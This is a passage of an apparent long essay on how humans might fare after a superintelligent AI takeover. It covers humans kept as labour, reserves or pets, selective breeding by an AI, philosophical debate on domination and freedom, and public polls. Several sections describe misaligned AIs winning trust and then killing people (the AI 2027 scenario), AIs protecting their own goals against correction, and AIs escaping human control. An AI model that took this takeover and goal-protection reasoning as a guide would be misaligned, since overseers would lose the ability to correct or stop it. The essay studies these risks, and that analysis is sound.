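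Human life under such an arrangement could resemble domestication, which need not be a catastrophe but might be worse for humans kept for their usefulness than for those kept for company. A house cat, kept mostly for company, no longer has to look for food and doesn't seem to have lost much by it. Hens are kept for their eggs and meat, and many live in cages or crowded sheds.

A more capable AI would find it easier to do without people, as well as easier to exterminate them or cooperate with them. A defender of the analogy could overlook this and argue that greater intelligence favours neither extermination nor cooperation because it makes both easier. Farmers rely on bees because nobody has yet built a cheaper pollinator, and if somebody did, beekeepers would lose their pollination income and have to rely on selling honey. Wolves and monkeys can't build substitutes for each other, which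 may be one reason their truce lasts. Biologists mostly see the partnerships that have survived, so examples from nature probably make partnership look safer than it is.

### Humans as batteries

In the film *The Matrix* (1999), machines grow people in pods and draw power from their bodies. A human body turns food into heat at about 100 watts, or roughly 2,000 kilocalories a day. Davidson and Hadshar use the 100-watt figure when they compare people with robots.

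Very little body heat could become electricity. The body is only slightly warmer than its surroundings, and thermodynamics limits any engine running between 37°C and 20°C to an efficiency of about 5.5%, which gives 5.5 watts per person. A power station that burned each person's food directly could get 35 to 40 watts. All eight billion people together would supply at most 44 gigawatts, about as much as 44 large nuclear reactors, and would consume 800 gigawatts of food energy.

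Exercise would help a little. Someone who pedalled a generator at 75 watts for eight hours a day would supply 25 watts on average but would have to eat about twice as much, so the machines would get back about an eighth of the energy in the food. Growing the food wastes far more energy than the human does. Crops typically store no more than about 1% of the sunlight that falls on them, while an ordinary solar panel turns about 20% of it into electricity. An AI that needed power would therefore cover the field with solar panels instead of growing food for human generators.

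### A reserve in case the machines fail

A better argument for keeping some people around is that people and machines break down for different reasons. A severe solar storm or an electromagnetic pulse could disable electronics over a large area without hurting the people there. The pseudonymous essayist A. Nobody, who otherwise expects extinction, suggests that an AI might keep humans as caretakers who could improvise repairs if its other safeguards failed in a disaster.

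Such an AI would keep only as many people as it needed, because each additional person uses resources and might cause trouble. It would also have a reason to keep them happy, since caretakers who rely on the AI for their comforts would want to repair it, while prisoners might use a disaster to escape. Rewiring their brains to make them obedient could destroy the inventiveness that made them worth keeping.

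But it would be hard to keep caretakers who were both safe and useful. If they relied on the machines for food, they would go hungry soon after the machines failed, as people do in Stock's blackout. To help, they would need their own farms and tools, and a good understanding of how the AI's equipment works. They could then live without the AI, and might decide to leave it switched off.

The size of the group is another difficulty. A few thousand people could probably sustain themselves for generations without serious inbreeding, and they could restart a generator or replace a burnt-out transformer with a spare, but they could not rebuild the chip industry. If AI now depends on tens of millions of people, a reserve that could restore everything might have to be about that large. For the smaller jobs, an AI could store shielded robots in a deep mine, and they would not need food. The writer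 A. Nobody concedes that an AI would not truly need humans and that they would at best add another layer of redundancy. Even that would be worth little once the AI had factories on several planets, because no single disaster could then destroy them all.

### Specimens and sources of information

Some people have written open letters to future AIs, giving practical reasons to spare humanity. Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2023), in *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, appeal to option value. An AI that isn't sure whether it will ever need humans can keep them and decide later, whereas extinction is hard to reverse. Chakrabarti (2025), in *Epistle to the Successor*, updates the letter and aims for arguments that don't assume a human point of view. *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don’t Turn Off the Simulation* suggests that humans might notice a superintelligence's blind spots.

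*Message to Any Future AI*, another of these letters, is meant for a young AI that is already cleverer than humans but still improving itself and far from omnipotent, as its author explains in a discussion of the letter. The author thinks preserving humans would have some small value to such an AI, and their atoms much less. That comparison leaves out the land and energy that people use.

Humans' option value, the chance that they will be useful later, is a reason to keep them only if doing so takes few resources. An AI would use the fewest resources by storing genomes, frozen embryos, brain scans and the contents of the world's libraries, which would take up very little room and wouldn't require living people. Living people would add evidence about how humans behave, but an AI wouldn't need eight billion of them for that. Primatologists, for example, have learnt most of what they know about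 wild chimpanzees from a few communities.

How the specimens lived would depend on what the AI wanted to find out. To learn how free societies develop, it would have to leave its subjects largely alone, but to study fear or disease it might interfere heavily in their lives. For this reason, a commenter on the 2023 appeal doubted that its arguments would encourage an AI to give people lives worth living, and suspected that they might replace the risk of extinction with a risk of great suffering.

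The economist James D. Miller, one of the letter's signatories, still thinks that people's best chance is for an AI to see some practical benefit in preserving them. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, by Miller, cautiously puts the chance of survival at between 10 and 40%. An AI that studied humans only as a means to something else would eventually learn what it needed. If it still found them interesting after that, it would be treating them more like pets than research subjects.

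### When machines become cheaper

Binder calculates that a robot that cost $30,000 and worked around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Slavery would delay the replacement of human workers, but not for long. Replacing forced workers would save less, because an AI would have to provide only the land, energy and materials needed to keep them alive. If it cost $10 a day to feed, house and guard each worker, and the robot replaced three of them working in shifts, it would pay for itself in a little under three years, leaving aside electricity and repairs.

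Some tasks may take longer to automate than others. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. He expects that machines would probably have learnt the last task by then. After that, an AI would not need human labour, even to teach robots. It might keep some people for longer as a reserve or as specimens, because they would be valuable for being unlike machines, but a few thousand would be enough.

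An AI that could manufacture its own workers would have little use for forced human labour at any stage. While it still depended on people, they would be working in the power stations and chip factories where sabotage would do it the most damage, so it would do better to pay or deceive them. By the time it could withstand sabotage, it would no longer need their work. Slavery lasted for centuries among humans, so forced labour can be stable in some societies, but slave-owners could not manufacture workers.

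Forced labour would last only while people produced more than it took to feed and guard them, and every improvement in robots would shorten that time. An AI might still keep slaves afterwards, but out of cruelty rather than for their work. Unlike forced labour, extinction is permanent, and an AI that protected people because it valued them would have no reason to stop when robots got cheaper.

Efficiency is therefore a strong reason to doubt that humans would remain a workforce permanently, but a much weaker reason to expect their deaths, because an AI can stop employing people without killing them.

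## Kept as pets: humans protected by an AI that likes or studies them

An AI that had no work for people might still keep them because it liked them or found them interesting. This is usually compared to keeping pets, a comparison much older than the computer. Some people have used it to reassure and others to frighten, and people retelling it later have often confused the two.

### From Butler's letter to Musk's Labrador

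Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, applied Darwin's theory to machines in a letter published by a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863. He predicted that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He thought people would probably be better off under the machines than in their present wild state, because humans on the whole treat their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep very kindly. He was probably not being entirely serious, since he farmed sheep himself and still included them in that list. The letter, reprinted in *A First Year in Canterbury Settlement With Other Early Essays*, ends by calling for a war to the death against every machine.

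Nine years later, in Butler's novel *Erewhon*, a learned man gives his country the same warning. He complains that many people seem ready to accept "so dishonourable a future" because they expect to be comfortable, and he persuades his countrymen to destroy their machines. So the comparison began as satire, and Butler wrote both the argument that humans would be comfortable and the objection to it.

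The most quoted line comes from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. In Life magazine, *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) described a wheeled robot that could push a block off a platform, and asked researchers where such machines might lead. One passage considers a computer that runs the economy or the nuclear arsenal and puts its own efficiency above its duties to people. Minsky said that once computers had control, humans might never get it back and would survive only as long as the machines allowed it. He added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." The remark was both a warning and a grim joke. In the same article, Minsky predicts a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, though he later insisted that the magazine had misquoted this forecast.

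In *Profile of Claude Shannon*, Liversidge (1987) asked Shannon, the founder of information theory, whether he could imagine being friends with a robot. Shannon said he could, very easily, and that he could picture a future in which "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans". Popular versions of the quotation add that he was rooting for the machines. He said that earlier in the interview, when Liversidge asked whether strong chess computers depressed him, and joining the two answers makes him sound as if he looked forward to human subjugation. The headline of TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* presents the remark about dogs as a warning, while the article itself treats it as a picture of companionship and mutual respect. The article is closer to what he meant, since the question was about friendship.

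Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak compared humans to pets first as a worry and then, within a few months, as a hope. Cult of Mac reported that in March 2015 he told an Australian newspaper that the future was scary and very bad for people, and wondered whether humans would be gods, family pets or ants that get stepped on. By June he was more optimistic. ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets* quotes him telling a technology conference that robots would be clever enough to realise they needed humans, and that "we want to be the family pet". He joked that he had started feeding his dog steak and chicken every night because he wanted to treat it as he would want to be treated, but his optimism seems to have been sincere. Snyder (2015), in *Apple's co-founder*, reported the talk under a headline that presented it as a definite prediction about everyone.

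Elon Musk, who was more worried at the time, said on the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson's radio show that people would be like a pet Labrador "if we're lucky". Somebody then suggested that the machines would keep the docile humans and get rid of the violent ones. The transcript, StarTalk's *The Future of Humanity with Elon Musk*, does not label its speakers, but Siegel (2015) attributes the idea to Tyson in *Elon Musk claims artificial intelligence will treat humans like 'labradors'*.

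Minsky and Musk both said people would be lucky to be kept as pets. They saw this as about the best people could hope for after losing control, and neither said it was likely. Bill Gates's comparison with cats and dogs in 2026 was a similar warning. By then Musk had become more hopeful, or more resigned. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that humans would make up a very small share of all intelligence, and that he wanted them at least to be "along for the ride". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, calls Musk's ideas about how to make AI turn out well confused at best.

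### Companions, zoo animals, wildlife and children

Musk's comparison of humans to a pet Labrador implies a definite owner, but most people who say "pet" don't specify what the keeper wants. The keeper's aims would determine how much freedom the humans had, and the word covers at least four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the AI must value | What humans may still decide |
|---|---|---|
| A companion bred to please | The company or amusement that humans provide | Small daily matters, but not whether or with whom they have children |
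| An animal in a zoo | The survival of the species, or the chance to study it | How to spend the day inside the enclosure |
| Wildlife in a reserve | Humans living in their own way | Nearly everything inside the boundary, including their laws and wars |
| A child under a guardian | Each person's own good | Whatever the guardian thinks they are mature enough to decide |

A pet is safe as long as it pleases its owner. Many owners are devoted to one dog and would not trade it for a better one, which protects that dog but not its breed as a whole. But the owner still decides whether the dog has puppies and when the vet puts it down.

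A zoo can value a species and still kill its members. In 2014 Copenhagen Zoo put down Marius, a healthy young giraffe, because the European breeding programme already had plenty of animals with similar genes. An AI that wanted the human species to continue might likewise see no reason to keep all eight billion people alive.

People in a reserve would have much more freedom and much less protection. Rangers don't usually step in when a lion catches a zebra, and an AI that valued wild humans might not step in during a famine. It would still set the reserve's boundary and would presumably forbid anyone to build a rival AI. It might also limit the population. Between 1967 and 1994, rangers in South Africa's Kruger National Park shot more than 14,000 elephants to keep the herds from growing.

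Guardianship sounds the kindest of the four because a guardian has to care about what is good for the child, while a zookeeper only has to care about having the animals. But an AI's guardianship of humans would last until the AI chose to end it, because humans, unlike children growing up, would never catch up with their guardian unless it enhanced them. In the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares wonder whether an AI that really cared about people might keep governing them by the values of the 2020s, when its training began, even if those values suited their descendants badly. It might also keep people apart so that they could never kill one another. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples rather than predictions.

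### Curiosity about humans

When Musk launched xAI in 2023, he argued that a "maximally curious" superintelligence would find humans more interesting than rocks in space and so spare them. Fortune (2023) agreed that it would probably be interested in humans, but doubted that this would be good for them. In Harlan Ellison's 1967 story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a supercomputer wipes out humanity except for five people, whom it tortures forever for entertainment or revenge.

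Musk's argument is stronger if the AI values finding things out for its own sake, because it would then keep studying after it had learnt something useful. People keep producing new things to study, such as languages, music and religions, whereas asteroids are much alike. People also produce more of these things when they are free, so a curious AI would have some reason to keep them in something like a reserve rather than a zoo.

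An AI that merely liked novelty would not need humans, because it could design new species and watch those instead. Human curiosity is often more selective. A historian, for example, would not swap a real medieval letter for a more entertaining forgery, because she wants to know what actually happened. An AI with a historian's curiosity would have a reason to protect existing humans, who are also the only living link to the civilisation that made it.

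Nobody knows how to train an AI to have one sort of curiosity rather than the other. Yudkowsky and Soares expect anything like curiosity in an AI to be a strange version of it. In one of their examples, an AI devotes a lot of resources to pursuing its version of curiosity without being conscious.

### Attachment learned from human writing

An AI might also become fond of people because it learnt nearly everything from them. Developers train language models to predict enormous amounts of human writing, and then to behave like a helpful character. That writing is full of parents who love their children and people who grieve for their dogs. *Beware Othering AIs*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, argues that humans are unusually good at being nice to one another because of their culture, and that they are passing this culture on to AIs much as they do to children.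 The post compares the fear of free AIs with the claim that freed American slaves would kill everyone, which turned out to be false.

A reader objected that children, unlike an AI, can't become unimaginably cleverer than their parents. That difference certainly affects whether humans could stop an AI that turned against them. It less obviously affects whether the AI would be fond of them, since many people outgrow their parents and still look after them.

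A more serious problem is that a model can predict the text of a loving letter without loving anyone, and it learns to write a swindler's letter from the same data. Any attachment to humans that survived a takeover might also resemble that of some European colonists, who learnt the languages and collected the art of the peoples they ruled while taking their land.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

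In August 2025, at the Ai4 industry conference in Las Vegas, Hinton said that trying to keep superintelligent machines submissive would not work, because they would find ways around any restraint. The only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. Evolution has given mothers instincts that make a baby's crying very hard to ignore. Hinton proposed deliberately building something similar into AI, so that, as Rafizadeh puts it, the AI genuinely values human well-being as a mother values her child's.

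Hinton admitted that he didn't know how to build maternal instincts into an AI. He expected that most superintelligences with these instincts would not want to rewrite themselves to remove them, because they would not want us to die. By the same reasoning, a misaligned AI would be hard to correct, because it would not want to lose the goals it already had.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and an old friend of Hinton's, told the same conference that his framing was wrong and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, preferred building collaborative relationships between humans and AIs. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of LeCun's own idea. LeCun wanted to build AI systems that can only pursue the objectives people give them, within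 fixed guardrails that include submission to humans and empathy.

Empathy is different from submission. A mother feeds her baby when it cries, but she decides what it eats and when it goes to bed, so Li has reason to object that the comparison leaves humans with very little say. However, an AI that had taken over would already have stopped submitting to humans, and would probably have stopped collaborating with them as Shear proposes. Of the three proposals, only care could still protect people then, so Hinton's idea is more useful as insurance against a takeover than as a means of control.

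Maternal instincts have limits even in mothers. In times of famine, some mothers have abandoned newborns they could not feed. The instinct evolved because children carry their mother's genes, and an AI has no similar connection to humans. The instinct also responds to signals rather than to kinship itself. A reed warbler will exhaust itself feeding a cuckoo chick several times its own size because the chick has a wide red mouth and begs loudly. People feel something parental towards pugs, which have big eyes and flat faces. An AI with a similar instinct might find something that triggers it more strongly than humans do.

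### What affection did to dogs

If no such creature existed, the AI could breed one from humans, much as people turned wolves into dogs. That process began at least 15,000 years ago, probably without planning, because wolves that tolerated humans did better around human camps. Deliberate breeding works much faster. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, letting only the tamest have cubs. Within six generations some of the cubs whimpered for attention and licked their keepers' hands.

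Victorian dog shows then rewarded looks, so breeders gave the bulldog a shorter face and a bigger head. The modern bulldog often struggles to breathe, and vets deliver most litters by caesarean because the puppies' heads are too large for the birth canal. Most owners adore their bulldogs, and nobody wanted the dogs to suffer. But affection did not protect the breed, because much of that affection was for the face.

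An AI could do something similar to people by deciding who had children. In twin studies, genes account for roughly 40% of the variation in personality. Suppose an AI allowed only the more docile half of people to become parents. The parents would be about 0.8 standard deviations more docile than average, and their children would inherit about 40% of that difference, or 0.32. After ten generations, or about 280 years, the average would have risen by 3.2 standard deviations, making the average person more docile than about 999 out of every 1,000 people today. The real change would be somewhat slower, since selection reduces genetic variation and parents pass on only part of the genetic effect. An AI could make the same change in fewer generations by editing embryos.

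This is what Tyson suggested, but without the killing. Everyone could be well fed and live a long life. An AI that wanted people to be happy could change them even faster. On StarTalk, Musk then imagined an AI that captured everybody and injected dopamine and serotonin into their brains.

Fondness doesn't have to lead to breeding, though. An AI attached to particular people might not want different ones, just as someone who loves an old mongrel doesn't want a different dog. The danger of being bred is greatest for humans kept as companions to please the AI. It is smaller for humans kept like wildlife in a reserve, since taming them would spoil what the AI valued about them.

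### A humanity edited to suit the AI

Yudkowsky and Soares think that even an AI that wanted to preserve humans would change them. Many people who love nature would happily remove the mosquitoes that kill children, or the parasites that eat other animals alive, if they could do it safely, because they want other things besides preserving nature. The AI would likewise have other preferences about what humans should be like. It might preserve "a version of humanity that it has edited to be more palatable to it", or let people develop while quietly steering them towards its own tastes.

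Conservation also supplies evidence on the other side. Some managers of American bison herds want the real animal, so they test for cattle genes and try to keep them out, even though a bison with a little cattle ancestry looks and lives much like any other. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that people hold back partly because their tools are crude, and that humanity would probably remove pain from nature if it could do so without side effects. That may be true, but nobody has been able to test it.

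The argument doesn't depend on the answer. An AI with many preferences and nearly unlimited power could satisfy all of them at once, so humans would stay as they are only if the AI specifically wanted them unedited. Some edits might be welcome, since few people would turn down immunity to cancer. If the AI asked first and accepted refusals, its edits would be more like medical treatment than selective breeding.

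*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, has two endings. In the "race" ending, an American company keeps using an AI that it suspects is misaligned, because a Chinese rival is close behind. The AIs win people's trust and build a robot economy, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. Drones hunt down most of the survivors. Robots scan the brains of the dead and store the results for study or possible revival.

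Later in the scenario, there are bioengineered creatures that are to humans what corgis are to wolves. They sit all day in office-like rooms, reading reports of what the AI is doing and excitedly approving of it, because this satisfies some of the AI's drives. An AI trained to please its users might well end up with a drive for approval, which these creatures would satisfy in place of real humans.

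This is one detail in a story, so it is evidence only of what some forecasters consider conceivable. It is also rather different from keeping humans as pets, because the AI in the story kills the existing humans and makes its pets afterwards.

### When altered humans no longer count as survivors

Dogs can still breed with wolves, and many zoologists classify the dog as a kind of wolf. By that biological standard, a line of very docile people would remain human for a very long time. Even the office creatures might count as human if they could have children with one of us.

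Redwood Research's test, which is based on informed consent, is stricter about sudden changes. But it applies to what happens to individuals, so it doesn't cover slow breeding. In the example, nobody's brain is rewired over the ten generations, and all of them die of old age. Someone applying the definition would record no killings and no extinction, although hardly anyone alive at the end would have the temperament of an average person at the beginning.

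Humans change a good deal without AI, so a large change doesn't by itself amount to extinction. A villager from the year 1300 might be appalled by how his descendants live, but he would be wrong to conclude that his people had died out. His descendants made most of those changes themselves, argued about them and reversed some. In a breeding programme, the AI would choose the direction of change instead, and it might breed out the human tendency to argue.

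The ability to refuse is therefore probably the best test of whether humanity has survived. While people can understand what an AI is doing to them, dislike it and say so, some of humanity remains, even if nobody listens. A docile population would lose that ability gradually, so humans would not die out in any particular generation. The creatures in *AI 2027* never had the ability, since the AI made them to approve. They would not be survivors of the takeover, even if they had human faces and most of our genes.

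## Would a well-kept life be acceptable?

Suppose an AI took over and treated people as well as the best owners treat their dogs, keeping everyone fed and healthy, altering nobody and rarely interfering. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that people would still be unfree, and that this alone would make such a future a disaster.

Sparrow reasons that you are free only if nobody can interfere with you at will. A superintelligence could interfere with anyone at will, however kind it was, so everyone living under one would be unfree. In *Freedom, AI and God*, a reply to Sparrow, Luck (2024) spells out the practical conclusion of this argument, which is that if we should want to be free, we should not want even a friendly superintelligence to exist.

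The claim about the AI's power is hard to dispute, since the AI holds effectively all power after a takeover. The claim about freedom, which Sparrow takes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, is much more controversial.

### Freedom as having no master

Pettit revives the ancient Roman idea that a free person is someone without a master. In an interview with Persuasion, he describes a slave whose master is kind and so gullible that the slave can easily outwit him. This slave can do almost anything he likes, but the Romans still considered him unfree.

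In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that one agent dominates another in a choice if it can interfere in that choice more or less at will. Interference could mean removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, lying about it or threatening to do any of these. Pettit's example is an employer who could sack employees for speaking out about the government but lets them say what they like at election time, so they speak only with the employer's permission.

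Pettit is concerned with this kind of power over what he calls basic liberties, the choices that matter for living well in a particular society, such as where to live and whom to associate with. A neighbour who can refuse to lend you a ladder has some power over you, but that does not make you unfree.

Power over these choices is compatible with freedom if the people subject to it can contest and control it. A parking fine interferes with a driver, but the traffic warden does not dominate her if she can appeal to an independent tribunal. If the warden alone can cancel the fine, she depends on his goodwill.

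People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look one another in the eye without having good reason for fear or deference because of the other's power. A tenant whose landlord can evict her next week will probably praise his poetry even if she thinks it is bad, whereas with a secure lease she could tell him so. If she criticizes it without that security, she still fails the test, because it depends on whether she has good reason to be afraid or deferential, not on whether she feels that way.

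Humans under a superintelligence would fail the test, and Sparrow expects them to work hard to please it, as cats and dogs do with their owners.

### A dog, a child and a citizen

A kind owner dominates her dog by this definition, yet few people think the dog's life is a tragedy. A good explanation is that dogs make few long-term plans for an owner to disrupt, whereas someone who spends ten years learning to build boats needs some assurance that nobody will then ban boats. Pettit can't explain it by saying that humans would mind being dominated and dogs don't, because he thinks people can be dominated without knowing it. In one respect the dog is safer than a human under an AI would be, because many countries prosecute owners who starve their dogs and nobody could prosecute the AI.

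Good parents also have a lot of power over their children. Luck cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that taking away parents' ability to misuse this power would also sacrifice the care and intimacy that children need. She wants parents to dominate their children as little as they can while still providing these things. If she is right, domination can be acceptable, at least for some people.

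But parents need this power because a three-year-old can't judge dangers such as traffic, however clever or stupid her parents are. An adult who runs her own life doesn't lose that ability when someone cleverer moves in next door. Luck does not claim that humans are too immature to govern themselves. An AI might create a world so complicated that adults could not cope without its help. The comparison would then be fairer, but the AI would have caused the incapacity.

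Citizens of a powerful state are a harder case for Sparrow, who writes that the ultimate check on governments is their citizens' capacity to overthrow them. But the people of Denmark probably couldn't defeat the Danish army, and it would be odd to call them slaves.

Pettit relies less on revolt. He wants citizens to deny the state the power to stop people leaving, to single out individuals, or to impose whatever laws it likes. They can do this through a constitution, independent courts, elections and protest. Under his "tough-luck test", if the state decides to build a prison near your home, you should have good reason to see this as bad luck rather than a sign that officials are hostile to you.

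An AI could follow much of this programme. It could apply the same rules to everyone and use a fair procedure to choose where to build the prison. But Pettit wants the people to impose these limits, and the AI would impose them on itself. Even a state that could crush a rebellion depends on soldiers and clerks, who are citizens and can refuse orders. An AI with enough robots would not need anyone's cooperation. So Sparrow seems to ask too much of governments but is still right about the AI.

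*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. The usual remedy for domination by an institution is to restructure its oversight or replace its officials, but this does not help when the domination comes from a gap in ability. Legislators can change a central bank's mandate, but a legal right to overrule a superintelligence would be worth little if nobody could enforce it. The paper also argues that Pettit's theory, which he developed for people with roughly comparable minds, may not be able to tell us what contesting a superintelligence's decisions would mean.

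Two other philosophers, Thomas Simpson and Niko Kolodny, think Pettit's standard is impossible to meet even without AI, because enough of your neighbours could always band together against you, so you would never be free. If they were right, an AI takeover would only replace one kind of domination with another. Pettit replies that a group that might form does not yet have power over anyone, whereas the customers in a café full of hostile racists do dominate someone who walks in, if each knows that the rest would back him up. A superintelligence would not have to find allies or discover its own strength, so it would still count as dominating us under Pettit's reply.

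A kind AI ruler might, however, stop companies, employers and violent husbands from dominating people. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies Pettit's idea to the companies behind today's AI, which governments struggle to hold to account because they work across borders and innovate quickly. In a 1997 passage that Luck quotes, Pettit wonders whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures" could sustain the kind of state he recommends. Under such an AI, people would have one master instead of several, but they could not appeal to anyone against it.

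### An AI that could never want to harm humans

Sparrow's hardest case is an AI that would certainly never harm people because it would never want to. He argues that it would still dominate them, since "if it wanted to 'eat' us, it could." He accepts that people might remain free if the AI's design made it incapable of wanting to act against their interests. But he is not sure something so restricted would count as an agent, and he doubts anyone could build it.

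The doubt about agency is weak. Luck points out that most of us cannot want to torture a child for fun, yet we are still agents. Many philosophers of religion think that God cannot want to do evil, but they don't conclude that God is not an agent.

An AI that could never want to harm people could still want to help them against their will. It might ban motorcycles, or forbid marriages that it expected to end badly. Pettit regards this as a clear example of domination, because the person who interferes puts his view of your interests above yours, even if his view is better. Sparrow's conclusion therefore holds for an AI that is merely incapable of malice, and he conceded more than he needed to.

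I think his argument fails against an AI that could never want to override a person's considered refusal about her own life. She would not need its permission for anything, and she could plan decades ahead. The AI would still have the power to crush her, but it could never want to, so she would have no reason to fear it or defer to it. Survivors of a takeover would be unlikely to have such an AI, though, because an AI that seized power against people's wishes would already have overridden a great many refusals.

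Luck doubts that we should want an AI that can't act against our interests. He imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to attack any alien civilisation that might build a superintelligence. With an AI that can't oppose us, humanity would go on to destroy or dominate all other sentient life. Luck thinks it would be better to have an AI that could step in and prevent the war, even though that AI would dominate us. He concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much freedom as we can have under a ruler that interferes only when it is right to do so.

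This argument is persuasive about the aliens but less so about freedom. Pettit's basic liberties have to be compatible with everyone else's, so they don't include a right to attack peaceful aliens, just as they don't include a right to burgle houses. An AI whose only power was to prevent such attacks would not restrict those liberties. But Luck's AI could interfere whenever it judged this right, and everyone would have to rely on its judgement. Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would deserve that much trust.

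Luck mainly argues that Sparrow's reasoning also gives us a reason to wish that God did not exist, because God could interfere with anyone and nobody could overthrow God or meet God as an equal. Someone who would welcome God's existence therefore has to reject one of Sparrow's premises. But some people accept the conclusion. The journalist Christopher Hitchens, for example, compared life under God to life in North Korea. Comparing an AI to God also favors the AI, because Luck's God is perfectly good by definition, while people could judge an AI only by what it had done so far.

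### If the AI never interfered

Some philosophers reject Pettit's view of freedom. Moen describes the "pure negative" view of Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, on which you are free to do something as long as nobody prevents you from doing it. On this view, someone's mere power to stop you doesn't make you less free, so people would be free if an AI left them alone. *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) argues that Pettit's answer to Kramer and Carter may force him to concede that domination doesn't limit your freedom if you think it serves your own best interests. A contented pet would then be free on Pettit's view too.

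But people who hold the negative view should still worry about the future. If there were a 0.1% chance each year that the AI would turn against humans, they would have a 90% chance of getting through a century safely, but only a 37% chance over a thousand years. An AI that protected its own goals from change might be much more reliable. The two views of freedom would disagree most about an AI whose restraint was certain, but people living under such an AI would find it hard to be sure of its restraint.

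Kolodny, whose theory Pettit discusses, thinks the main problem is inferiority rather than power. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit thinks that on Kolodny's account Torvald could solve the problem through goodwill, by neither using this power nor approving of it, whereas on Pettit's own account only a change in the law or culture would be enough. Kolodny also holds that only a natural person can make another inferior, which seems to rule out an AI. Depending on a machine might be less humiliating than depending on one's husband, but humiliation was only part of Nora's trouble. She also could not legally borrow money without her husband's consent, and even if he had shown her goodwill, he could have withdrawn it at any time.

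### Whether comfort could make up for it

A kind AI might offer people so much that they would not care about their status. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* says that individual humans may still thrive in a world that AI increasingly dominates, because they would benefit from its immense wealth and technology. That essay is about a peaceful transition, but a kind AI could share just as much wealth after a takeover. Parents whose child was dying of leukaemia would probably accept a lot of domination for a cure. Sparrow himself allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets, though he thinks we should see this as a threat rather than a promise.

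*Cognitive Comparability* calls good results the best argument for rule by AI, but objects that people would need an independent way to judge them. A superintelligence could influence the measures people used to assess its performance, and might be the only one able to tell whether those measures were any good. This problem is serious when people are judging whether a culture is flourishing or an economy is growing in the right direction, but much smaller when they are judging a treatment for childhood leukaemia, because parents can see whether their child is alive.

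The answer also depends on whether we ask before or after a takeover. Luck imagines a flight on which the worst outcome is a fatal crash and the best is a hijacking that everyone survives. You would not need to know the odds to decide against boarding. If Sparrow is right about life as a pet, we similarly have a good reason not to build a superintelligence. But after a takeover it would be too late to make that choice, and we could reasonably hope for an AI that treated us gently. A life that would be unacceptable as the aim of a research programme could still be much better than the other lives available to us.

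### Dependence that people choose

People often choose to put themselves in someone else's power. A patient under anaesthetic is at her surgeon's mercy, but she agreed to the operation, it will end, and she can sue if the surgeon does something outrageous. A takeover is different because nobody agreed to it. The AI could ask for people's consent afterwards and promise to step down if they withdrew it, but it would keep the promise only as long as it wanted to.

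*Cognitive Comparability* considers how people might keep the ability to correct or switch off a superintelligence. The AI might value being open to correction, or decide that accepting correction was wise, but either way people would still depend on what it wanted. People might build it so that it could not escape, though no one has shown how to do this for such a capable system. It might also be too weak to escape, but then it would hardly be a superintelligence.

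People could also lose the ability to withdraw through the gradual handover that Russell describes, even if a legislature voted properly on every step.

### What people say they would accept

Nobody seems to have run a sound survey of which future people would accept after a takeover. The closest thing to one is the questionnaire that accompanied Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports answers from the first 14,866 people to complete it. Tegmark asked who should be in control if superintelligence arrives, and which of his twelve scenarios people preferred. The respondents volunteered, so they were probably unusually interested in the subject.

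The descriptions may also have influenced their answers. In Conn's summary, which Tegmark offered as a quick guide to the scenarios, the humans in the zoo "lament their fate", so readers know before choosing that these humans are unhappy. Most of the scenarios don't involve a takeover, so people could name their ideal society without saying which kind of AI rule they would tolerate.

Later polls are about how much power to give AI. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that three-quarters of 2,000 US adults surveyed wanted strong regulation of AI development. In a poll of US voters for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a campaign for human control, 77% agreed that AI must stay under human control, with people able to stop it when needed, while 11% preferred to give it more independence for speed and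 scale.

Young voters seemed much more willing to hand over power in a poll by Rasmussen and the Heartland Institute. According to Beliefnet, 41% of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 supported giving an advanced AI authority over most public policy decisions. Some of the difference may come from the wording, since speed and scale are not very attractive reasons to give up control. People who would let an AI set policy might also feel differently about one they could never remove.

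## Equals: humans and AIs bound by law, property and agreements

Humans and AIs could in principle live under the same laws, own property, sign contracts and take each other to court. Someone who would never accept an AI master, however kind, might still accept living alongside very powerful AIs on these terms.

Humans and AIs could be equal in moral standing, legal rights or power. Two beings have equal moral standing if their interests matter equally. They have equal legal rights if the same rules protect both and a court will hear either, and equal power if each could stop the other from getting its way. Beings are often equal in one of these ways but not in another. A newborn baby has full moral standing and can inherit a house, but has no power. A company can also own a house, although hardly anyone thinks the company itself can suffer.

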